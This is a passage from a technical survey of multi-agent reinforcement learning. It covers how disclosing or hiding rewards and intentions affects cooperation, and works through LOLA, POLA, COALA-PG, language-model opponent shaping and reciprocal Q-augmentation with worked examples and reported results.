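So far the designer has decided how much each agent knows. An agent can also learn to make its own reward easier or harder to infer. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), one agent, Alice, knows which of several goals is rewarded in the current episode, and the other, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. Alice trains alone, without access to Bob's reward or a model of him.

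The method compares Alice's policy for the current goal, $\pi_g$, with her average policy over all goals, $\pi_0$. If the two differ in some state, an observer can learn something about the goal from her action there. Her modified reward is

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_g(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big],$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different the two distributions are. A positive $\beta$ rewards Alice for revealing the goal and a negative one for hiding it. The policy update has a second term that directly adjusts how much her action reveals in the present state, while the modified reward steers her toward states in which she can reveal or hide more later.

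Suppose there are two equally likely goals. If Alice always goes left for one and right for the other, her average policy is an even split, and the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If she goes up in both cases, the divergence is zero. At $\beta = 0.025$, revealing the goal earns her about 0.017 a step, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

Strouse and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid with goals in the two upper corners. With a positive $\beta$, Alice moved sideways at once and so revealed the goal with her first step. With a negative $\beta$, she went up as far as she could before turning. Neither choice made her path longer. They then froze her policy and trained Bob with REINFORCE. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it.

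In a second game, each agent needed a key before it could enter the correct door. Alice could take the key for that door, or follow a longer route to a master key without revealing which door was correct. With a positive $\beta$ or none, she took the short route, and Bob reached the door first or at the same time in nearly every episode. With a negative $\beta$, she learned to take the master key in about half the training runs. When she did, Bob reached the door first or at the same time much less than half the time.

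In both games, Bob wasn't told the goal, and his performance depended on what Alice's actions revealed about it. But the divergence measures what a perfect observer could infer, which a less capable partner might miss. Alice also didn't learn while Bob adapted, so the experiments don't show whether hiding the goal would still work against an opponent that keeps learning.

### Knowing who the partner is

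A designer might also reveal an agent's identity. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents that chose partners and then played a prisoner's dilemma with them. Each agent saw its partner's last 1, 5 or 10 actions. In half the settings it also saw a number that identified the partner. Each setting had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

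With a one-step history, adding the identity significantly reduced the share of interactions that ended in mutual cooperation, to below 0.3. With the longer histories, the share stayed above 0.5 even when agents saw the identity, and did not differ significantly from the share without it.

Son and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in what each kind of agent has to learn. When identities are visible, an agent can learn a separate response to every partner. A defector only has to learn to exploit the agent it picks, but cooperators attract many partners, so they have to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. A longer history makes it easier to respond to behaviour regardless of who the partner is.

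This study is indirect evidence about reward disclosure because it varied what agents knew about identity and past actions, while their rewards stayed the same and no agent received another's reward. The agents also learned to play the game by deep Q-learning, a value-based method, and used an actor-critic method only to choose partners.

Temporary identities don't necessarily have this effect. In Baker's three-agent game, the agents could also tell each other apart, using random codes that changed every episode. An agent could use the codes to remember how another had behaved a few rounds earlier, but it couldn't learn a fixed response to that agent during training.

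## Full reciprocal disclosure between learning agents

Under full reciprocal disclosure, each agent knows the other agents' rewards. In the one-shot running example, however, this doesn't change what plain gradient learners do, because each agent's gradient is $-1$ regardless of what it knows about the other's reward.

The same thing happened in repeated play when Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models on the running example's payoffs. Each model's prompt gave both players' rewards and the previous round's moves, and each model learned by PPO from its own reward. Both learned to defect and ended up earning 1.00 a round. In a variant, one model also received a running count of the episode's outcomes, and both still ended up earning 1.00 a round.

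Disclosure matters only if the policy or the update rule uses the disclosed rewards. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a policy that can observe agent 2's reward still learns to defect, so disclosure can change the outcome only through the update rule.

### Differentiating through the other agent's step

LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, is the best-known update rule that uses another agent's reward. Let $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be the two agents' expected returns. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is about to take an ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$:

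$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Instead of improving its return against agent 2's present policy, agent 1 improves $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, its return after that step. For a small step this is approximately

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to $\theta_1$ and treat the last factor as a constant, which gives the update

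$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha\Big[\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient. The second is a product of two factors. One measures how much agent 2's policy matters to agent 1, and the other measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's gradient. Agent 1 can't compute the second factor without information about agent 2's reward. (LIO, the method in which agents learn to pay one another, differentiates through the same kind of step.)

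The extra term is zero in the one-shot running example. Neither payoff contains a product of $p$ and $q$, so neither agent's choice affects how much the other gains by changing its own. The part that Foerster and colleagues drop by holding the last factor constant is zero for the same reason. Two agents with full reciprocal disclosure and the LOLA update therefore still learn to defect.

The stag hunt does have such a product. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for a joint hunt, 1 for foraging, −2 for hunting alone), the expected rewards are

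$$V_1 = 4pq - 3p + 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_2 = 4pq - 3q + 1.$$

The first factor is $4p$ and the second is 4, so agent 1's gradient becomes $4q - 3 + 16\eta p$. At $p = q = 0.5$, the ordinary gradient is $-1$ and both agents learn to forage, but with $\eta = 0.2$ the new gradient is $+0.6$ and both learn to hunt. If both agents use this rule with $\eta = 0.2$ and otherwise take small, equal steps, they reach the joint hunt whenever $p + q$ starts above 0.83. This is true of 65% of starting points, compared with 12.5% that lead to the joint hunt under the ordinary gradient.

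### Why memory brings the term to life

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 can make its next move depend on agent 2's last one, and this creates the missing product. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $a$ after a defection and $a + r$ after a cooperation, so that $r$ is its degree of reciprocity, while agent 2 simply cooperates with probability $q$. In the long run agent 1 cooperates with probability $a + rq$, and the average rewards are

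$$V_1 = 1 - (a + rq) + 3q \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_2 = 1 - q + 3(a + rq).$$

Agent 2's gradient is now $3r - 1$, so agent 1 can make it positive by reciprocating enough.

An ordinary learner doesn't discover this. Its gradient with respect to $r$ is $-q$, because for it reciprocating only means cooperating more often. LOLA adds $\eta(3 - r)\cdot 3$ to that gradient. With $\eta = 0.2$, the sum is $1.8 - 0.6r - q$, which is positive for every $r$ and $q$ between 0 and 1. Agent 1's reciprocity therefore rises to 1, and agent 2 learns to cooperate once $r$ has passed one third. LOLA adds nothing to the gradient with respect to $a$, which stays at $-1$, so agent 1 also learns to defect after a defection. It therefore plays tit-for-tat, and both agents get 3.

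The same rule, with the same information, can produce either cooperation or a one-sided outcome, depending on the size of the assumed step. With $\eta = 0.1$, agent 1's gradient for $r$ is $0.9 - 0.3r - q$, which turns negative when agent 2 cooperates a lot. If the agents make small updates, they then settle at $r = 1/3$ and $q = 0.8$. Agent 1 gets 3.13 a round and agent 2 gets 1, the same as it would get from mutual defection.

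### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With exact gradients, they classed 81% of the LOLA results as tit-for-tat, against 21% for ordinary learners. With gradients estimated from sampled play, they classed 66% and 20% that way. These rates are hard to interpret. Mutual cooperation gives a reward of −1 and mutual defection −2, so if a fifth of the ordinary pairs had really cooperated through tit-for-tat, their average reward would have been about −1.8, but it was −1.98. The rewards are clearer evidence. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 with exact gradients and −1.17 with sampled ones.

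LOLA also stopped the circling in repeated matching pennies. With exact gradients, 98.8% of LOLA results were at the even split, compared with none of the ordinary results.

The paper then paired different learning rules in the prisoner's dilemma, including a second-order version that assumes its partner is itself a LOLA learner:

| Agent's learning rule | Reward against an ordinary learner | Reward against LOLA |
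|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

A designer does better with LOLA if the partner uses either of the first two rules, and an ordinary learner also gains when its partner switches to LOLA. The last row is relevant to the definition of full reciprocal disclosure, which requires each agent to know that the others know its reward. Each agent in a LOLA pair wrongly assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. Correcting that assumption in one agent lowered both agents' rewards, to −1.17 for the corrected agent and −1.14 for its partner.

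The sampled version uses agent 2's realised rewards rather than its whole reward function. It estimates the second factor from played episodes by multiplying those rewards by the log-probability gradients of both agents' moves. It still needs agent 2's policy parameters, so Foerster and colleagues built a variant in which each agent fits a model of the other's policy to the actions it has seen. In the Coins game, LOLA agents with access to the parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and those with a fitted model about 60%. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. The fitted model replaces disclosure of only the policy, because the update still contains agent 2's reward.

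### The same behaviour in different parameters

LOLA succeeded with policies defined by five probabilities, but it did not work reliably with neural networks. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the problem to how the designer parameterises the policy. Gradient steps of the same length in parameter space can change behaviour a little or a lot. Two networks that behave identically but have different weights can therefore behave very differently after one LOLA update.

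This affects which outcome the agents reach as well as how fast they reach it. Zhao and colleagues used an invertible linear transformation to mix the parameters of the five-probability policy, so the agents could still express every policy they could before. LOLA then never found tit-for-tat. The problem is worse when agent 1 has to model agent 2 from its actions, because actions don't reveal the parameters and agent 1's update depends on which parameters it assumes.

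Their replacement, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures change in behaviour. Agent 1 looks for the policy that maximises

$$V_1\big(\pi_1', \pi_2'(\pi_1')\big) - \beta\,D\big(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_1'\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones and $\beta$ sets the penalty. Agent 2's expected reply, $\pi_2'$, solves the same kind of problem with agent 2's own reward. Because everything in the formula depends on behaviour alone, agents that start with the same behaviour end with the same behaviour, provided each problem has a single solution. LOLA is what remains after replacing the returns with straight-line approximations and the behavioural penalty with distance between parameters.

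Solving this exactly is usually too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with repeated gradient steps. They tested it in prisoner's dilemmas in which each cooperator pays 1 and each agent receives $f/2$ for every cooperator. The running example corresponds to $f = 1.5$, and lower values make cooperation harder. With five probabilities, tuned LOLA found tit-for-tat at every value of $f$ above 1 they tried, but with neural networks it failed at the lower ones. POLA succeeded with both and kept most of its performance under the transformation. (A run counted as tit-for-tat if the pair earned over 80% of the best reward and each agent cooperated less than 65% of the time after its partner defected, which is a loose standard.)

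When agents used recurrent networks that read the whole history and $f = 1.33$, LOLA pairs often learned to defect, while POLA pairs cooperated in nearly all cases. POLA agents also mostly defected against a program that always defects. In this setting, POLA worked about as well with a fitted model of the other agent as with the agent's actual parameters. In Coins, it worked slightly less well with a fitted model. POLA requires a lot of computation because each update uses many simulated episodes. The experiments assumed full knowledge of how the environment works.

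### Agents that predict each other's decisions

LOLA lets agent 1 see how agent 2 learns. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, also lets agent 1 see how agent 2 decides. Before acting, each agent can predict what the other will do against it and respond to that prediction. This lets the agents interact even in a one-shot game.

In a simplified case, agent 2 copies agent 1's action, except that with probability $e$ it responds independently. Cooperating directly lowers agent 1's reward by 1, but it raises agent 2's chance of cooperating by $1 - e$, which adds $3(1-e)$ to agent 1's expected reward. Cooperating is therefore better for agent 1 when $e$ is below two thirds. If $e$ were instead the chance that agent 2 does the opposite, agent 2's chance of cooperating would rise by only $1 - 2e$, and the limit would be one third. Both limits follow from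 the requirement that agent 2's degree of reciprocity exceed one third.

When both agents predict each other, agent 1's prediction of agent 2 contains agent 2's prediction of agent 1, and so on without end. Hutter breaks the regress by requiring each agent to respond independently with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, set to 0.001. Suppose both otherwise copy what they predict, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be their chances of cooperating when they respond independently. Then

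$$p = \varepsilon v_1 + (1-\varepsilon)\,q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q = \varepsilon v_2 + (1-\varepsilon)\,p,$$

which together give

$$p = \frac{v_1 + (1-\varepsilon)\,v_2}{2 - \varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the two equations reduce to $p = q$, so they don't determine how the agents behave. With a small positive $\varepsilon$, every chain of predictions ends in one agent's independent response. Even if agent 1 gives its independent response directly in only one decision in a thousand, that response accounts for about half of what both agents do. Agent 1's gradient with respect to $v_1$ is $(2 - 3\varepsilon)/(2 - \varepsilon)$, which is positive when $\varepsilon$ is below two thirds and close to $+1$ at Hutter's setting.

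The agents still have to learn to copy, and ordinary gradient learners don't. In Hutter's experiments, the payoffs were ten times those of the running example, and the agents updated after every one-shot game. Ordinary learners ended in mutual defection even though each could predict the other. LOLA learners whose assumed step equalled their real one averaged a payoff of about 29 out of 30 after 1,000 updates. Mutual cooperation was almost guaranteed when the assumed step was three times the real one.

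Hutter also started ordinary learners close to the copying policy, and their cooperation began to decay after a few hundred updates. A calculation in the running example's units shows why. If agent 2 copies but cooperates only 90% of the time when it responds independently, agent 1 gets 2.9 by copying too and 3 by cooperating unconditionally, so its gradient leads it away from copying. Once agent 1 cooperates unconditionally, agent 2 does better by defecting. LOLA's extra term opposes agent 1's move away from copying because it accounts for how agent 1's policy affects agent 2's next update.

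The large payoffs were deliberate. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the ordinary gradient by ten but LOLA's extra term by a hundred, because that term is a product of two reward derivatives. A designer who rescales rewards therefore has to adjust the assumed step too, or the shaping may become too weak to matter.

### Where transparency doesn't help

In the game of chicken, each agent prefers the other to give way. In Hutter's version, each agent gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if both go straight. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 40. Ordinary learners end up with one agent always swerving and the other always going straight, for an average reward of 20.

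An agent with a well-chosen assumed step could push its opponent into swerving, an advantage that didn't appear in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent with an assumed step of 3 earned 33.0 against an opponent with a step of 1, which earned 9.8, and 39.4 against an opponent with a step of 10, which earned 1.0. But if both designers choose a step of 3, each agent averages 21.2, barely more than ordinary learners get. With the linear approximation from the original LOLA paper and a large assumed step, both agents could end up going straight, each expecting the other to swerve.

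Shaping can cause a milder version of this in games without a crash. Hutter describes a game where agents choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and receive $-(x+y)^2 + 2x$ and $-(x+y)^2 + 2y$. Ordinary learners reach $x + y = 1$ and a total reward of 0. LOLA learners that also anticipate each other's steps each raise their own number, expecting the other to lower its own. With an assumed step of 0.1, they reach a sum of 1.31 and a total reward of −0.82. A variant called stable opponent shaping (SOS) limits the extra term and preserves the better outcome when both agents use it. However, a LOLA learner exploits an SOS learner, so designers choosing between the two algorithms face a prisoner's dilemma.

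### Learning to shape without the other agent's policy

LOLA needs the other agent's reward, its policy or a model of it, and its learning rule. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) remove all three requirements in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* by letting the agent observe its partners as they learn. Each long training episode is a sequence of many games. The partners update their policies between games, while the learning-aware agent keeps its parameters fixed, remembers every game, and updates only at the end. Its return over the whole sequence includes the effect of its early moves on its partners' later behaviour, so it can learn to influence them with an ordinary policy gradient on its own reward.

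Assigning credit is difficult because partners usually update on a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of 100, a single action has only about a hundredth of the influence on the partner's update, but that update changes all 100 games that follow. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with the remaining return of the current game divided by the batch size, and with the average return over the whole batch after the partner's update. It adds up the contributions from the parallel games instead of averaging them. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the earlier method MFOS gives the current game too much weight. In their experiments with recurrent networks, groups trained by MFOS fell into defection.

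Who the agents trained with determined whether they cooperated:

- Against ordinary learners, the learning-aware agents practised extortion. They pushed their partners into cooperating while cooperating less themselves.
- When two agents that had learned extortion met and continued training, they moved to cooperation, because neither could push the other around.
- In mixed groups of ordinary and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware ones learned to cooperate with each other, even when they started from pure defection.
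- Groups containing only learning-aware agents could not escape defection.

In the last case, no agent changes its policy while another is observing it, so none can learn that reciprocity would lead a partner to cooperate. Agents get that experience from playing with the ordinary learners. They received no label for the kind of partner they faced and had to infer it during play.

This analysis also explains why LOLA cooperates. A LOLA agent simulates an ordinary learner that starts from its actual partner's policy. If it simulates only a few steps, that learner still resembles the partner, which resists extortion. After 20 steps the learner no longer resembles the partner, and both agents try to extort each other and earn little. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new ordinary learner against one of the 20-step policies and finding that the policy extorted it. Adding some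 of the ordinary gradient back to the many-step update improved the LOLA agents' results.

In a two-player version of the river-cleaning game, agents could also temporarily freeze each other with a beam. COALA-PG agents led ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning and to use the beam less. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did against agents trained by other methods, because a cleaner river produced more apples. COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly when they played each other.

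### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to the language models described above. One model, the shaper, played five consecutive episodes of 20 rounds each. Its opponent updated after each episode, while the shaper updated only after all five, using its total reward across them. The shaper's prompt included a count of all outcomes since the first episode, while the opponent's included no history beyond the last round. As before, both prompts described the game's rewards.

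| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the first row, the opponent ended up nearly always cooperating with a shaper that nearly always defected, although unconditional defection would have given the opponent a reward of at least 1. During training, the shaper sharply reduced its cooperation, held it for a while at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then lowered it slowly. By then the opponent may have defected too rarely to learn that defection gave a higher reward. Opponents with three other starting policies did no better, ending with rewards between 0.01 and 0.07.

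The same method helped both players in the stag hunt (4 each for a joint hunt, 3 for deserting, 1 each for foraging, 0 for hunting alone). Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners foraged, but every pair with a shaper hunted. In the last row, the designers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the opponent's description of the game unchanged. The pair still learned to cooperate, so the opponent didn't need to know about the change. Giving the shaper the sum of both players' rewards didn't work because the shaper then cooperated while the opponent defected, as the earlier analysis of changing only one agent would predict.

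A separate comparison shows that a designer could easily mistake a lucky starting policy for shaping. In chicken, an ordinary learner that received the extra outcome counts earned 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, which looked like an effect of the information. When the designers changed the words the opponent used for its two actions, which also changed its starting policy, the better-informed learner earned 1.00 and its opponent 3.00.

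All of these results come from one model with about two billion parameters that answers with a single word and can't negotiate.

### Reading the other agent's program

An agent could go further and read its partner's policy. In the theory of program equilibrium, players submit programs that receive each other's source code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so rewriting one line of the partner's code would end cooperation. A more robust program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, guarantees that two FairBots will each find this proof, even though they seem to face the same regress as Hutter's agents. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without disclosing their rewards. Knowing a partner's program is enough to predict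 its action, but knowing its reward also helps predict how its designer or training process will change the program.

Neural networks are hard to read, so Lin and colleagues represent policies as source code. OpenAI's model o4-mini reads the other agent's program, writes a program in response, and revises it using error messages and the rewards it earns in test games. The two agents take turns doing this.

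The experiments used three coordination games in which both agents always receive the same payoff, and a foraging task in which two agents must be next to food to collect it. The agents reached the best outcome almost immediately in the coordination games, but their performance in the foraging task varied widely and fell in later rounds, so the method returned the best pair of programs from its history.

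Neither kind of task is a social dilemma, and the method would probably fail in one. Only the language model that writes a program reads the partner's code, so the finished program can't react to that code. In the one-shot running example, the best response to such a program is to defect, so the agents would write programs that defect. Sustaining cooperation would require programs that read each other's code when they act, as FairBot does.

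### Mutual disclosure and one-sided knowledge

The case for mutual disclosure rests mainly on the prisoner's dilemma, where pairs of agents that accounted for each other's learning came close to full cooperation, both in repeated games and in Hutter's one-shot game. But these agents had access to much more than rewards, and methods without this access could still produce cooperation. In chicken, the same access let each agent press for its preferred outcome, and mutual transparency brought almost no gain. Disclosure seems to help most when both agents prefer the same reachable outcome to the one they would otherwise settle into, and least when they disagree about who should give way.

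One-sided knowledge doesn't always harm the agent that lacks it. An ordinary learner got −1.54 against LOLA, better than the −1.99 it got against another ordinary learner. The language model that ended with 0.10 did far worse than it would have against another ordinary learner, even though it had the same description of both players' rewards as the shaper that exploited it. The shaper's advantage came from its longer memory and from an objective that spanned several of its opponent's updates. Disclosing rewards to both sides did not protect the opponent, which would have needed some way to stop cooperating when the shaper didn't cooperate in return.

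Accurate knowledge of a partner's reward does matter to an agent that uses that reward in its updates. In the stag hunt with $\eta = 0.2$, suppose agent 2 is an ordinary learner whose designer has secretly given it a weight of $-1$. Both agents start out hunting 90% of the time. Agent 2's modified reward is $3p - 3q$, so it soon learns to forage. Agent 1, still using agent 2's original reward, calculates a gradient of $4q - 3 + 3.2p$. This is $+0.2$ at $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so agent 1 keeps hunting alone and receiving $-2$ a round, because it still calculates that hunting will draw agent 2 back.

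If agent 2's modified reward is disclosed to agent 1, agent 1's extra term vanishes, because $3p - 3q$ contains no product of $p$ and $q$. Agent 1's gradient is then $4q - 3$, so it starts to forage once agent 2 hunts less than three quarters of the time, and both end with 1. When the modification is secret, agent 1 gets three units less per round and agent 2 ends three units ahead, a lead that the weight of $-1$ rewards. Agent 2's designer therefore has no reason to disclose the reward voluntarily, so agent 1's designer would need a way to verify it, or an update rule that checks agent 1's predictions against what agent 2 does.

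## Training without access to other agents' rewards

Most of the methods described so far, including weighted sums, LOLA and the Reciprocator, require agent 2's reward, so agent 1's designer cannot use them if agent 2's designer won't disclose it. But agent 1's own reward can be a guide to agent 2's. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* develops this idea for two agents that see the whole state of the game and each other's actions. The method, RQA, assumes that the agents face similar choices, so that whatever would benefit agent 1 in agent 2's position probably benefits agent 2.

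### Swapping the two positions

Agent 1 has a critic $Q_1(s, a_1, a_2)$, which estimates its own return after both agents act in state $s$. RQA builds on this critic in four steps:

1. A recurrent network condenses agent 2's recent behaviour into a short summary. A second network takes this summary, the state and a possible action $a_1$, and predicts how agent 2 would respond. Call this prediction $\hat a_2(a_1)$.
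2. Agent 1 evaluates its own critic with the roles reversed, entering the predicted response as its own action and $a_1$ as its partner's. The result stands in for agent 2's return.
3. Agent 1 trains two policies. One maximises its own value plus the swapped value, and the other maximises its own value minus the swapped value.
4. During play, agent 1 starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running score of how much agent 2's actions disappoint it. If the score passes a threshold, agent 1 uses the defecting policy for a fixed number of steps.

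The two values in the third step are

$$Q_1^C = Q_1(s, a_1, a_2) + \lambda_C\,Q_1\big(s, \hat a_2(a_1), a_1\big),$$

$$Q_1^D = Q_1(s, a_1, a_2) - \lambda_D\,Q_1\big(s, \hat a_2(a_1), a_1\big),$$

where the designer sets the weights $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_D$.

In a single round of the running example, if agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will cooperate, the swapped value is 3 when agent 1 cooperates and 0 when it defects. If it predicts that agent 2 will defect, the values are 4 and 1. The difference is 3 either way, which is what agent 2 gains from agent 1's cooperation. Agent 1's gradient is therefore $3\lambda_C - 1$ for the cooperative policy, the same as with an explicit weight on agent 2's reward, and $-1 - 3\lambda_D$ for the defecting policy.

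The threshold for $\lambda_C$ is one third here, but it rises to one half if agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will copy it. The swapped values are then 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, because agent 2 gives up some reward when it cooperates in return. The calculation omits agent 1's gain from that cooperation, since the first term averages over agent 2's current policy instead of using the predicted response.

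The paper adds RQA to multi-agent soft actor-critic (MASAC), a method that also gives each policy a bonus for acting randomly. For the cooperative policy, the gradient of the training loss is

$$\sum_{a_1} \nabla\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\Big[\tau\log\pi_1(a_1\mid s) - \bar q_1(s,a_1) - \lambda_C\,Q_1\big(s,\hat a_2(a_1),a_1\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is the strength of the bonus, and $\bar q_1(s, a_1)$ is agent 1's own value averaged over agent 2's policy. Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so the last term makes actions that seem to help agent 2 more likely. For the defecting policy, that term becomes $+\lambda_D\,Q_1(s,\hat a_2(a_1),a_1)$, which makes the same actions less likely.

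### Deciding when to defect

The running score $G_t$ adds up the difference between what agent 1 expected from a cooperative partner and what it got:

$$\delta_t = \sum_b \pi_1^C(b\mid s_t)\,Q_1^C(s_t,a_1,b) - Q_1^C(s_t,a_1,a_2), \qquad G_t = \max(0,\,G_{t-1}+\delta_t).$$

Agent 1 uses its own cooperative policy $\pi_1^C$ as the model of a good partner. The swapped value doesn't depend on agent 2's actual move, so it cancels out of $\delta_t$. The score therefore measures only agent 1's losses, and errors in agent 1's estimate of agent 2's interests can affect the score only through the policies trained on that estimate.

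If agent 1's cooperative policy cooperates 90% of the time in the running example, each defection by agent 2 raises the score by 2.7 and each cooperation lowers it by 0.3, so nine cooperative rounds cancel one defection. Later cooperation can therefore make up for an occasional lapse, but if the threshold is above 2.7, agent 2 can defect every tenth round without ever triggering punishment.

The punishment also has to last long enough. If agent 2 can defect $m$ times before agent 1 responds, it gains 1 each time. If agent 1 then defects for $K$ rounds, agent 2 gets at most 1 a round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Defecting therefore leaves agent 2 worse off only if $K$ is greater than $m/2$.

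### Exploitation and its remedy

The experiments used three repeated matrix games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the running example's payoffs. In the traveler's dilemma, each agent names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both agents get that number. If they differ, the agent who named the lower number gets that number plus 2 and the other gets the lower number minus 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other.

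An agent that always used the cooperative policy did badly against a selfish PPO learner. In the prisoner's dilemma it earned 0.7 a round to its opponent's 3.7, close to the 0 and 4 that a prosocial agent and a selfish one should reach. Switching between the two policies changed the result:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Traveler's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cooperator | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
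| PPO learner facing it | 3.7 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Total for two PPO learners | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Total for PPO and a pre-trained switching agent | 5.99 | 8.00 | 19.3 |
| Total for PPO and a switching agent that is still learning | 5.99 | 7.98 | 16.8 |
| Best possible total | 6 | 8 | 20 |

The row where both agents learn at the same time is the most useful for a designer, since it requires no earlier training. In that row, switching brought the PPO learner to full cooperation in the first two games. In the traveler's dilemma, the improvement from 14 to 16.8 is smaller than the variation between runs.

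The paper also reports that pairs of cooperative RQA agents outperformed QMIX, a method that trains agents on their total reward. This comparison is less convincing because a method that maximises total reward should easily find mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent that cooperates adds 2 to the total whatever the other does. QMIX's failure to find it suggests a problem with its settings or exploration rather than with sharing rewards.

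Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, the river-cleaning game with a freezing beam from Meulemans and colleagues' experiments. Social welfare was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 for PPO with a switching agent and 18 for PPO with a fixed cooperator. This order is uncertain, with five runs each and standard deviations of up to 5, but use of the beam could plausibly explain it. The defecting policy subtracts the partner's estimated value, so it learns to harm the partner, and here it did so with the beam. The switching agent fired about 60,000 times during training, and the fixed cooperator 31,000 times. A frozen partner cannot clean the river, so the punishment also reduces the punisher's own harvest.

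### How much access the method needs

RQA never reads the other agent's reward during training, but the paper's claim that it needs no privileged access is too strong. Agent 1 has to see the full state and every action agent 2 takes. The average $\bar q_1$ in the policy gradient also contains agent 2's actual policy:

$$\bar q_1(s,a_1) = \sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a_2).$$

(MASAC uses two critics and takes the lower estimate.) Agent 1 has no access to agent 2's policy, so the paper uses agent 1's own policy in its place for the running score, but it doesn't do so here. A designer without access to agent 2's policy could use the predictions of agent 2's behaviour instead.

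Choosing the algorithms' settings may also require reward disclosure. In the paper, every algorithm was tuned on each game to maximise cumulative reward, a term also used there for the two agents' total. A designer who cannot see agent 2's reward cannot compute that total, so has no direct way to choose $\lambda_C$, the threshold or the punishment length by the same standard.

The games must also be similar for both agents, though the payoffs can differ. In one test, agent 1 kept the payoffs of the running example, while agent 2 got 7 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 9 for defecting alone and −4 for cooperating alone. Agent 1's cooperation raised agent 2's payoff by 11, but agent 1 would estimate a gain of only 3 using its own critic. That estimate is far too low but has the right sign, and pairs of cooperative RQA agents still reached the best total.

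The method can do harm when the other agent's real rewards differ from the ones agent 1 calculates for it. Suppose agent 2 gains only 0.5 from agent 1's cooperation. With $\lambda_C = 1/2$, agent 1 still calculates a gain of 3 for agent 2, so its gradient is $+0.5$ and it learns to cooperate. Each time it cooperates, it loses 1 and agent 2 gains 0.5, so social welfare falls. If the formula used agent 2's real reward, the gradient would be $-0.75$.

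Every test used two agents and five or ten runs. In a larger group, agent 1 would have to identify which agent had caused its loss, and a punishment like defecting might also harm cooperative agents.

### Estimating rewards in larger groups

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) applies a similar idea to groups of up to twelve PPO learners. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies that model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

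An agent can add these estimates to its own training reward, as it would real rewards. Alternatively, it can leave its reward alone and change the number that scales each policy-gradient step. To do this, it calculates how much better each of the others did than its own critic expected, and adds a weighted average of these scores to its own. An action then gains credit if the others do better than expected after it.

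The study compares both versions with agents that have access to the real rewards, using the lever-and-door game Escape Room, the river-cleaning game Clean Up and the apple-harvesting game Commons Harvest. The table gives the group's total reward over eight runs:

| | Escape Room, 5 agents | Clean Up, 5 agents | Commons Harvest, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | −0.3 | 248 | 211 |
| Real rewards of others added | 17.0 | 1,530 | 657 |
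| Estimated rewards of others added | 0.0 | 1,512 | −1,604 |
| Estimates used in the policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 416 |

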